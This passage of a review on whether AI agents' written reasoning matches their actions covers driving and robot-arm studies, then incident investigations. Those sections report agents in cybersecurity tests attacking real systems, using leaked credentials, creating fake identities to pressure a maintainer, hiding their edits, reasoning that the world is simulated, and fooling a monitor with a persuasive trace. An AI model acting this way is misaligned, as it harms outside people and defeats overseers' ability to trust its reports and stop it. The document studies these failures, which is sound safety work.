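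*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a link across 13 models, ten of them built for driving. The researchers asked each model questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red, and separately measured the error in the model's path. The correlation between accuracy on these questions and path error was −0.1, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. The questions also test how well a model understands a scene, not whether it explains its own path correctly.

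Chembu and colleagues also replaced models' reasoning with text that called for contradictory behaviour. Alpamayo-1.5's path never changed, and OpenREAD's path stayed the same whenever it had the camera images. This kind of intervention can reveal that a model bypasses its reasoning, but they tried it on only one scene.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a similar result from a large collection of driving questions and plans. Removing the written reasoning barely changed the models' plans, whereas removing information about the car's state and route made the plans much worse. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training. But if a car's speed and route nearly determine where it should be in a few seconds, even a model that uses its reasoning to plan would gain little from it.

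### Pinocchio, a critic of driving models

Foutter and colleagues then tried to make driving models more consistent by training them with a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that estimates the probability that two parts of a trace agree. Pinocchio checks the five pairs from their behavioural definition of faithfulness, which are listed in the table below.

The researchers collected 40,000 traces to train the critic. Gemini wrote some, the driving model wrote others, and the rest contained deliberate errors, such as a justification taken from a different scene. Gemini then labelled each pair as consistent or inconsistent. Four people checked a sample of 100 traces, and Gemini's labels matched their majority view in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

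During reinforcement learning, the driving model's reward depends on the accuracy of its path, its use of the right format, and the sum of the logarithms of the critic's five probabilities. If the critic gives every pair a probability of 0.9, this sum is about −0.5. If it gives one pair 0.1 and the rest 0.9, the sum falls to about −2.7. One clear contradiction therefore lowers the reward far more than slight uncertainty about all five pairs.

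The table shows how often Gemini judged the results consistent on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The driving model had trained on scenes from the United States. "Reference reasoning" is a rival method in which a judge rewards the model for reasoning like that in the annotated examples.

| Pair | Before reinforcement learning | Path reward only | Reference reasoning | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
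| Image and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Description and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and decision | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Decision and path | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and path | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

Foutter and colleagues report gains of 4% and 18%, which are the percentage-point differences between 61.4% and the two figures to its left. On American scenes, Pinocchio led the rival method by only 2.4 points. Pinocchio's advantage came entirely from the two pairs that involve the path, and its path error was only about 4% higher than with the path reward alone.

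Rewarding only the path also raised the traces' overall consistency rate from 27.7% to 43.4%. This is evidence against the idea that training on outcomes alone must make a model's actions less consistent with its words. The model had probably often stated a sensible decision and then steered badly, so learning to steer better made its path match what it said.

Some of Pinocchio's gain may come from learning Gemini's standard for consistency, because Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the final results. The critic also measures only whether the trace and the actions are consistent, so a model whose trace had no effect on its actions could still receive the full reward.

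The researchers expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations, so they had Gemini edit hazards, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, into 66 of the German scenes. They counted a success when the model recognised the hazard, gave it as the reason for its response and planned a suitable path. The model trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%, hence the claim that it was 1.6 times as responsive. These percentages match 5 scenes out of 66 and 3 out of 65, a difference of only two scenes.

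The model's path and its reasoning differ more. With Pinocchio, the path responded suitably to the hazard in 32% of the scenes, or about 21, but the reasoning explained the response in only 5 of these. Someone reading the reasoning would have missed most of the times the car was about to react. The reasoning also sometimes described a response that the path did not carry out. In a scene with a cyclist, the model trained only on the path wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up, and Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without braking.

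### Stopping the reasoning early

Duan and colleagues measure how much a robot's action depends on its reasoning by interrupting it. They let the model write the first i parts of its trace, force it to output an action, and compare this with the action it chooses after the full trace. They call the result action faithfulness:

AF<sub>i</sub> = ‖A<sub>i</sub> − A‖₁

A<sub>i</sub> is the forced action and A the final one. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between their components. For example, suppose a robot arm would move 3 centimetres forward and 2 down after the full trace, but 1 forward and 1 down if forced to act after writing only its plan. The score is then 2 + 1 = 3. A score of 0 means that the rest of the trace made no difference to the action, and a higher score suggests that the action depends more on it.

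They used the measure to check Fast ECoT, a method for making robots faster. Their model took about five seconds per step to write a full reasoning trace on a simulated arm. Fast ECoT cuts this to about two seconds by having the model write all the parts of the trace at once, basing each part on the previous step's version of the parts before it. A second version takes 0.7 seconds by acting on whatever text is ready while the model updates the rest in the background.

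The first version was about as faithful as the original for most parts of the trace. It scored slightly lower when the model had to act before listing the visible objects, possibly because that list changes often and the model was using an old copy. The second version generally scored lower, which Duan and colleagues attribute to the longer delay between the reasoning and the movement. Although its actions depended less on the text, the second version performed better than the original, succeeding in 77.5% of simulated trials compared with 70.3%, and in 70% of trials on a real arm compared with 64%.

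The scores were also notably low when the model had to act before writing any reasoning, so its first choice of action was already close to its final one. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because they built on a model that had never needed to reason in words. The result also raises a doubt about the measure. If a half-written trace leads to an action further from the final one than no trace does, a high score may partly come from interrupting the model in the middle of a format it has learned to complete. Changing what the text says is a better test of whether its content matters.

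### Changing the words

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, made such changes in a simulated robot arm. The arm's model, which *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) introduced, writes a short reasoning trace and then outputs ten movements at a time. The researchers chose ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the camera image doesn't reveal which one the robot should do. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box".

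| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The model's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Reasoning based on the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows differ only in the reasoning. Correct reasoning raised success by 48 percentage points, with gains in all ten tasks. The images fitted every task equally well and the instruction named the wrong objects, so the arm could only have got the right goal from the reasoning.

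The reasoning didn't fully control the arm, though. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success in the last row would be 5 to 15 points below normal, but it was 38 points below. The instruction probably also influences the movement directly, although two conflicting texts might also confuse the model.

They had earlier put the wrong objects into the reasoning on three other sets of tasks, where the scene makes the goal clearer. This lowered success by only 3 to 6 points, compared with about 20 on the tasks above. The same explanation could reconcile these results with the driving studies, because a car's cameras, speed and route provide most of the information needed to drive, whereas a robot arm with ten possible tasks needs text to specify which one to do.

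Training also affects whether a robot model acts on its written reasoning. *DeepThinkVLA* reports that a model that had only imitated written reasoning did no better than one without any when the researchers changed how the robot's actions played out. Success fell by 32.0 points in one and 31.6 in the other. To fix this, the researchers rewarded the model for completing tasks. *ARC* (2026) warns that a robot model can learn to write good reasoning while still choosing its movements from the images. When the reasoning connected each action to its intended effect, the part of the model that generates movement attended much more to the text. This is weaker evidence than Trinh and colleagues' intervention, because a component can attend to text without changing its output.

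If a robot arm's stated reasoning does guide its movements, a supervisor can use that reasoning to correct the arm as well as to predict what it will do. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which rewriting a robot's reasoning once per attempt, based on human feedback, raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

### Checking a plan before the robot moves

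A robot can also fail to do what it says because it lacks the skill. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model writes that it needs to pick up the soup and then grasps the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the model's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. Someone who read the plan would know what the robot was trying to do but would sometimes be wrong about what it would do.

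Their method checks the movements against the plan while the robot runs:

1. After the model writes the next step of its plan, it generates ten possible sequences of movements. Each continues until the model signals that it needs to think again.
2. A simulator plays out each sequence and produces an image of how it would end.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares this image with the one from the start of the task and judges whether the sequence achieves the written step. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

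With these checks, the robot completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. The checks improved success on new combinations of learned skills by up to 15 percentage points. They helped most when the researchers changed the camera angle and the background, but the robot still succeeded only 45% of the time in that setting.

The checks make the written step a better predictor of the movement. Because GPT-4o uses the text to select the movement, the text also influences what the robot does, whatever happens inside the robot's model. But nothing in the procedure checks the plan. If the model writes that it needs the wrong tin, the checks favour movements that pick up the wrong tin. GPT-4o also evaluates only how a sequence ends, so it could still approve one in which the arm passes dangerously close to someone's hand.

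All these experiments took place in simulation, where Wu and colleagues could predict the result of a movement by running copies of the same simulated world. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and errors in either could let bad movements through.

### Robots that stop writing

Writing out reasoning takes time, so many researchers are trying to keep its benefits without the delay. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) uses reasoning dropout, which removes random amounts of the reasoning during training. The model learns to act with or without written reasoning, and the researchers switch the reasoning off when the robot runs. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) also uses dropout. It found that text about movements was more directly useful for control than high-level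 task descriptions alone, although a supervisor would probably most want to read those descriptions.

Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, tested whether a robot needs to read its written reasoning. They trained three versions of the same model. The first never learned to write reasoning. The second learned to write it and read it before each action. The third also learned to write it, but the part that generates movement could never read what the model was currently writing. All the tests were in simulation.

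| Test | Never learned to write | Learned to write, can't read it | Reads it before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects in changed conditions | 67.6% | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Driving | 46.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% |
| Tasks that need memory | 60.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| One of these: pressing a button a set number of times | 7.7% | 74.3% | 73.3% |

Learning to write reasoning improved the models, but reading their current reasoning added no measurable benefit. Writing and reading it also took time. When handling objects, the third version prepared its next movements in 147 milliseconds, compared with 495 for the second.

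The third version is a working example of a car that uses its images to produce its words and its path separately. Any trace it writes may still predict the car's movement but, by design, can't affect it.

The button task is different because the camera image doesn't show the number of presses so far. Both versions that write keep a running list of completed subtasks, which they read at every later step. The version that never learned to write has no list and nearly always fails. So if a robot relies on its notes as memory, an observer can expect them to influence what it does next, even if its description of the current scene has no effect.

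Some robots seem to need their reasoning while they work. In *ICLR* (2026), a robot that reasoned in visual form did worst when it skipped the reasoning entirely, but it did as well reasoning at every eighth step as at every step. The evidence is thin because each version made only ten attempts at one task.

If a robot skips the text, a supervisor has nothing to read. Lu and colleagues suggest it could still write an explanation while it moves. That might help someone understand a long movement or predict the rest of it, but it would come too late for them to stop the beginning.

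Wu, Matsushima and Ota go further and replace the text with internal vectors that the model never turns into words. To make these "continuous thoughts" shareable and verifiable, as language is, they require a second copy of the model, whose weights are a running average of the first's, to choose the right movements using the same thoughts. People still can't read them. The method raised average success on subtasks by 40.4% on one real robot and 26.3% on another, compared with an existing model, π<sub>0.5</sub>. If gains like these hold up, developers will have a practical reason to give up readable reasoning. Supervisors would then have to interpret the vectors with other tools, or watch the robot.

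### Motion that shows its goal

Roboticists have long studied how people predict what a robot will do from its movements alone. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa introduced the distinction between legible and predictable motion in 2013. Predictable motion is what people expect if they already know the robot's goal, usually the shortest path to it. Legible motion lets people who don't know the goal work it out early.

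Suppose two cups stand side by side on a table and a robot reaches for the left one. If its hand moves in a straight line, it heads almost equally towards both cups for most of the way. If the hand first swings out to the left, the route is longer, but a watcher can soon rule out the right cup. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), legible motion typically exaggerates the movement towards the goal in this way.

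*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the formula for legibility, which goes back to the 2013 work:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path so far) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Both integrals run from the start of the movement to its end. P is the probability that a watcher assigns to the true goal after seeing the path up to time t, and f(t) is a weight that is larger early in the movement. The result is a weighted average of the watcher's confidence in the true goal.

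For the two cups, suppose a watcher judges the robot's goal at four moments, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. On the straight path, the watcher gives the left cup probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, so the legibility is (2 + 1.8 + 1.4 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.62. On the curved path, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, so the legibility is 0.84. The watcher is certain by the end of both paths, but has more time to react with the curved one.

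*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested the idea on a physical robot that people and an automatic system steered together. The system predicts which object the person wants, and legible motion shows the person that prediction. Participants put in 27% less effort because they could tell sooner that the robot had identified the right object and let it finish. Average task time rose 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

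Someone who meets a robot in a corridor mainly wants to know which side it will pass on, rather than its final destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* compares motion that signals the passing side with motion that signals the destination. It finds that the effects of legible motion depend on which of the two it signals and on whether the person is distracted.

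Legible motion can be useful even if a robot writes nothing, but the curve of the hand's path shows only which cup the robot will take, not why. The watcher also has to know what the possible goals are. A designer could use the same calculation to make the robot appear to reach for the wrong cup, but only until the hand has to move to the right one, whereas a robot that writes a false statement about its intention never has to correct it.

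### What a body adds to a tool call

Clumsiness is a common cause of say-do gaps in robots. A software agent that writes that it will delete a folder succeeds if it issues the command with the right path, but a robot that writes that it will pick up the soup may still grasp the cream cheese. A gap caused by clumsiness is no evidence that the robot had another aim, so a robot's say-do gap is hard to interpret without knowing how skilled the robot is.

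Robots also have to act quickly, which gives their designers a stronger reason to shorten, delay or remove the text. But a movement takes time and people can see it, whereas a tool call can take effect before anyone has read it. Someone who sees a robot's hand curving towards the wrong cup may still be able to stop it.

It is harder to say whether having a body makes the text itself less influential. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a text-only agent usually followed borrowed reasoning over the map it was shown, while contradictory reasoning left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged. But Trinh and colleagues' simulated arm often followed its altered reasoning, so producing movements instead of words can't by itself explain the difference. What the robot can already learn from its cameras and instructions and whether its design lets the text affect its movements seem to matter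 more.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from recorded driving or simulation. Foutter and colleagues scored paths that no car ever drove, so small errors could not build up and the model could not correct them. The experiments on real robots measured success, speed or human effort, but not whether the robot's reasoning was faithful. None of these studies isolated the effect of a body by giving one model the same scene and having it describe its movement in one version and carry it out in the other.

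## Investigations of incidents on real systems

In most of the experiments described so far, the models' actions had no real consequences. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's AI testers each reported that agents had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, in one case over more than 1,800 actions, so investigators could compare the agents' stated reasons with what they did.

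### Anthropic's first account and its retraction

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden text. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during such exercises. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products.

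In July, Anthropic had described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude's reasoning had regularly called the internet a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real targets believing they were part of the exercise. Anthropic retracted this account in September, writing that it should have avoided strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

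The July account treated the reasoning traces as faithful. For the second account, Anthropic read the traces again, interrupted the models with questions, examined their activations, and used resampling. To resample, investigators return to a point in the record, change something the model had read or written, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it still takes the harmful action.

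Resampling doesn't rely on what a model says about itself, but it has other weaknesses. The model's earlier misconduct is often still in its context, which may encourage further misconduct. In longer reruns, another Claude model has to invent the tool results. Anthropic says it trusts the traces and the answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Models did most of the grading, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

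### Claude Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

Anthropic considers the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model's task was to hack a fictional company. It reached the real internet after about 30 actions and soon decided to upload a malicious package to a public software repository, expecting a simulated employee to install it. Instead, the package was installed by 15 outside systems, which all apparently belonged to security companies that scan new software. Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of these companies to enter its live database.

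In its reasoning, the model generally described all this as a simulation. It once wrote that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and in the next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real repository would not be okay. It then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When the security scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

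Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly said the system was real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. It attributed 72% of the results to the simulation and did not address whether the system was real for the rest.

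The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original model, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, and the copies hadn't read a prompt that ruled out internet access. But the prompt doesn't explain why Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even while looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

Anthropic then reran the model from two points before the upload, adding details such as real or fake security certificates to make the internet look more real or more simulated. At the second point, Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. In reruns from there, evidence of a real system raised the share in which the model wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the 88% and 45% figures describe the same reruns, the model wrote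 that the internet might be real and still acted outside the exercise in at least about 33% of them (88 + 45 − 100).

This is the same kind of test as changing the date on which someone last opened the "renders" folder. If Mythos 5 was acting because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence against that belief should have made it act less often. The belief did have some effect. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Mythos 5 apparently had to be nearly certain that the host was real before it would stop, so its talk of possible harm was a poor sign that it would stop.

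Mythos 5's own recent activity also seemed to make it more likely to continue. In another experiment, a message from the user said that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when this message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Without the message, it never stopped.

### Answers that changed with the question

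Anthropic also paused the record at many points to ask Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package and the harm began.

The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. The effect is modest, and a model might speculate more when a question is private. But the evidence about the internet was the same in both cases, so at least some of the answers reflected something other than that evidence.

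Confronting Mythos 5 with its own doubts seldom made it more cautious. In one exchange, it said there was a 5% chance that its target was real. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. Across the cases in which it had admitted some possibility of harm, it switched to saying it was certain that its actions would do no harm 56% of the time, and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time. Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of a belief, though a model might also have no stable belief to report.

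The model's activations gave only weak evidence of hidden doubt. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short written explanations. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool's explanation indicated that the surroundings were real, but these explanations can include made-up details. In other cases, the explanation described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but this may only have summarised what the model was writing. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

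### Models with other explanations

An unreleased research model of similar ability lost its target when the test environment automatically shut down the target machine. The model used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real, concluded that the internet was a complete replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

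The model seems to have acted on its stated belief, but Anthropic's reruns suggest that this was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model always stopped. The statement strongly influenced its actions, much as borrowed reasoning did in the map experiment, but the model seldom concluded by itself that the situation was real and then acted on that conclusion.

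Anthropic also asked the research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of these it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. This doesn't strictly break its promise to spare real targets, but the promise does little to restrict the model if it can decide for itself which targets are real.

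Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different reason for its attack. It had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and it wrote plainly in its trace that the website was real. When Anthropic asked about this, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. Evidence that the company was real should therefore not change its actions, but evidence that it lacked permission should. The table shows this pattern. Rows are comparable only within a model, because the measures differ between models.

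| Model | What Anthropic changed | Share of reruns in which the model acted against its target or carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Evidence that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | A line stating this unambiguously | 0% by the original route |
| Research model, after recognising the company | Nothing | 94.5% |
| | A fictional company name or other fake details | 100% |
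| | Reasoning that began by stating the situation was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7, after finding the company | Nothing | 69% |
| | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| | A notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's stated reason was therefore more faithful than Mythos 5's, but it was still a bad one. In reruns of key moments, the model's reasoning questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that the permission didn't cover such a system.

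In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it broke into an outside machine that it described as part of the exercise. The harness partly caused this gap between what the model said and what it did. Anthropic hasn't yet investigated this incident in the same depth.

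### A monitor that accepted the explanation

Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitor is a model that checks records of agents' work afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the activity permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

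OpenAI found the opposite in its own tests, where monitors generally did best when they could read everything. Mythos 5's trace contained a false reason for thinking its actions were harmless, and a monitor that accepted that reason would clear those actions.

In another case, removing the trace would have hidden the evidence. The monitor caught the research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. A different safeguard, which checks each proposed action before it runs, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because its run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. It might be better to use one monitor that checks only the actions and another that reads the reasoning, so that neither a persuasive trace nor an ordinary-looking command determines the verdict by itself.

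### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, except that it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models, also with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

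In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

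In its first report, AISI couldn't determine when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used replays to examine this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When the record of a job becomes too long for a model to read, the harness replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer wasn't an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

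After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it stopped in most runs but still continued in 3 of 25.

Here the answers varied while the conduct stayed the same, whereas the models in Kang and colleagues' study always promised to comply but varied in their conduct. In both cases, the statements don't help predict conduct. Asking Mythos 5 about harm would have shown that it could recognise the harm, but not whether it would attack.

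The comparison is close to a fair test of whether acting matters, because the model and its context are the same in both versions. But the question draws the model's attention to harm in a way the task does not. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Some of the discrepancy may therefore come from models not considering whether an attack was harmful while they worked. Also, judging an attack harmful isn't the same as promising not to carry it out, so this is not quite a say-do gap.

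Anthropic reports a similar mismatch outside cybersecurity. In a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 fixed prices and rationalised doing so, although it had previously described price-fixing as unethical. As with the research model's promise about real targets, Claude Fable 5 could keep its general view and argue that its own conduct was an exception.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in their main comparison, including Mythos 5, attacked after saying that an attack would cause harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. But the result depends on how the question is worded. When they asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear discrepancy between their answers and their actions.

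These replays seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic placed its line in the latest tool result, before the model had committed to the upload, whereas AISI placed its clarifications in a long summary of an attack already under way. Anthropic's experiment with reminders also suggests that an instruction affects Mythos 5 less once the model has taken further steps.

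### Justifications that all point the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave when they asked it whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as evidence that the maintainer was a planted character, though many human programmers use such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial.

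All the invalid justifications the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also produced more of these justifications than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive is to complete the task.

As in Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 became more certain as the attack went on, and said more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed the tool results from 25 of these runs. It judged that the results were evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, evidence for one in 1, and neutral in 6.

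The summaries may have reinforced the belief. The original summary in AISI's incident called real people "personas", so the model was reading its own guess as part of the record. Yuan and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which agents store unsupported conclusions as facts. The researchers replaced this wording with neutral terms in all their replays, and the attacks continued, so the wording can't be the whole cause.

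A model that trains in simulations may also learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation while excusing reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. In one, it decided to pay for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox anyway, and the websites in those tasks were indeed mock-ups. However, this behaviour became less common over the course of training, and Anthropic didn't find a definite root cause.

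### OpenAI's agents and the question of motive

In another of the summer's incidents, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the incident, with an exercise the model couldn't complete honestly and a message board where other agents had left notes on how to carry out the attack.

Anthropic tested current Claude models, and none of them attacked. It had also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. That version attacked in 38% of runs. This suggests that such training can make this kind of attack more likely, but it can't establish what OpenAI's agents were trying to do.

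Agents' own reasoning is more direct evidence of their motives, but agents that read one another's notes may repeat one another's reasons, so the same reason given by many agents may not be independent evidence. As Anthropic's retraction illustrates, a reason can also recur throughout a record without controlling the action.

### From a few cases to a rate

Anthropic found three of its incidents by scanning about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, and the fourth among records that this scan had missed. A later search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. Investigators who start from harmful runs can learn how often agents that attacked had said they were in a simulation, but a supervisor who reads such a statement needs to know how often agents that make it go on to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for the rate of simulation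 awareness in the company's internal traffic, so the statement alone is probably a poor warning of an attack.

The agents were also working under unusual conditions, on offensive exercises without the usual cyber safeguards, and several couldn't reach a solution by permitted means. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the conditions don't fully explain it. Although a faulty prompt in some of AISI's runs had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

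Both organisations built sets of simulated exercises to look beyond single cases. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Whenever these models did serious harm, they had stated that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but called the people bots or actors. Claiming that something is fake is a warning sign in these tests, even if it isn't the true reason for the action.

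But in a simulated exercise, a model that says it is in a simulation is right. It may behave differently when people can be hurt, so the replays may overstate how often it would attack a real target. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are especially hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It attempted the final stage of an attack in 32% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating harmful actions in simulations as important evidence, because the July incidents show that models can also say they are in a simulation when they are not.

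Awareness of being tested can also make models look safer than they are. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5.1 attempted the final stage in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, but the newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Anthropic suggests that better training explains at least some of its newer models' improvement. It found less biased reasoning in a version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises in respecting boundaries. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently separate better alignment from greater awareness of the test.

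The models' reasons for not attacking may be more useful than the low attack rates. When Opus 5 held back, its stated reasons were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 never attempted the final stage either, but its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles, as were Mythos 5's in the runs where it gave up. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such models might attack more often if attacking were easier, but they haven't tested this by removing the obstacles.
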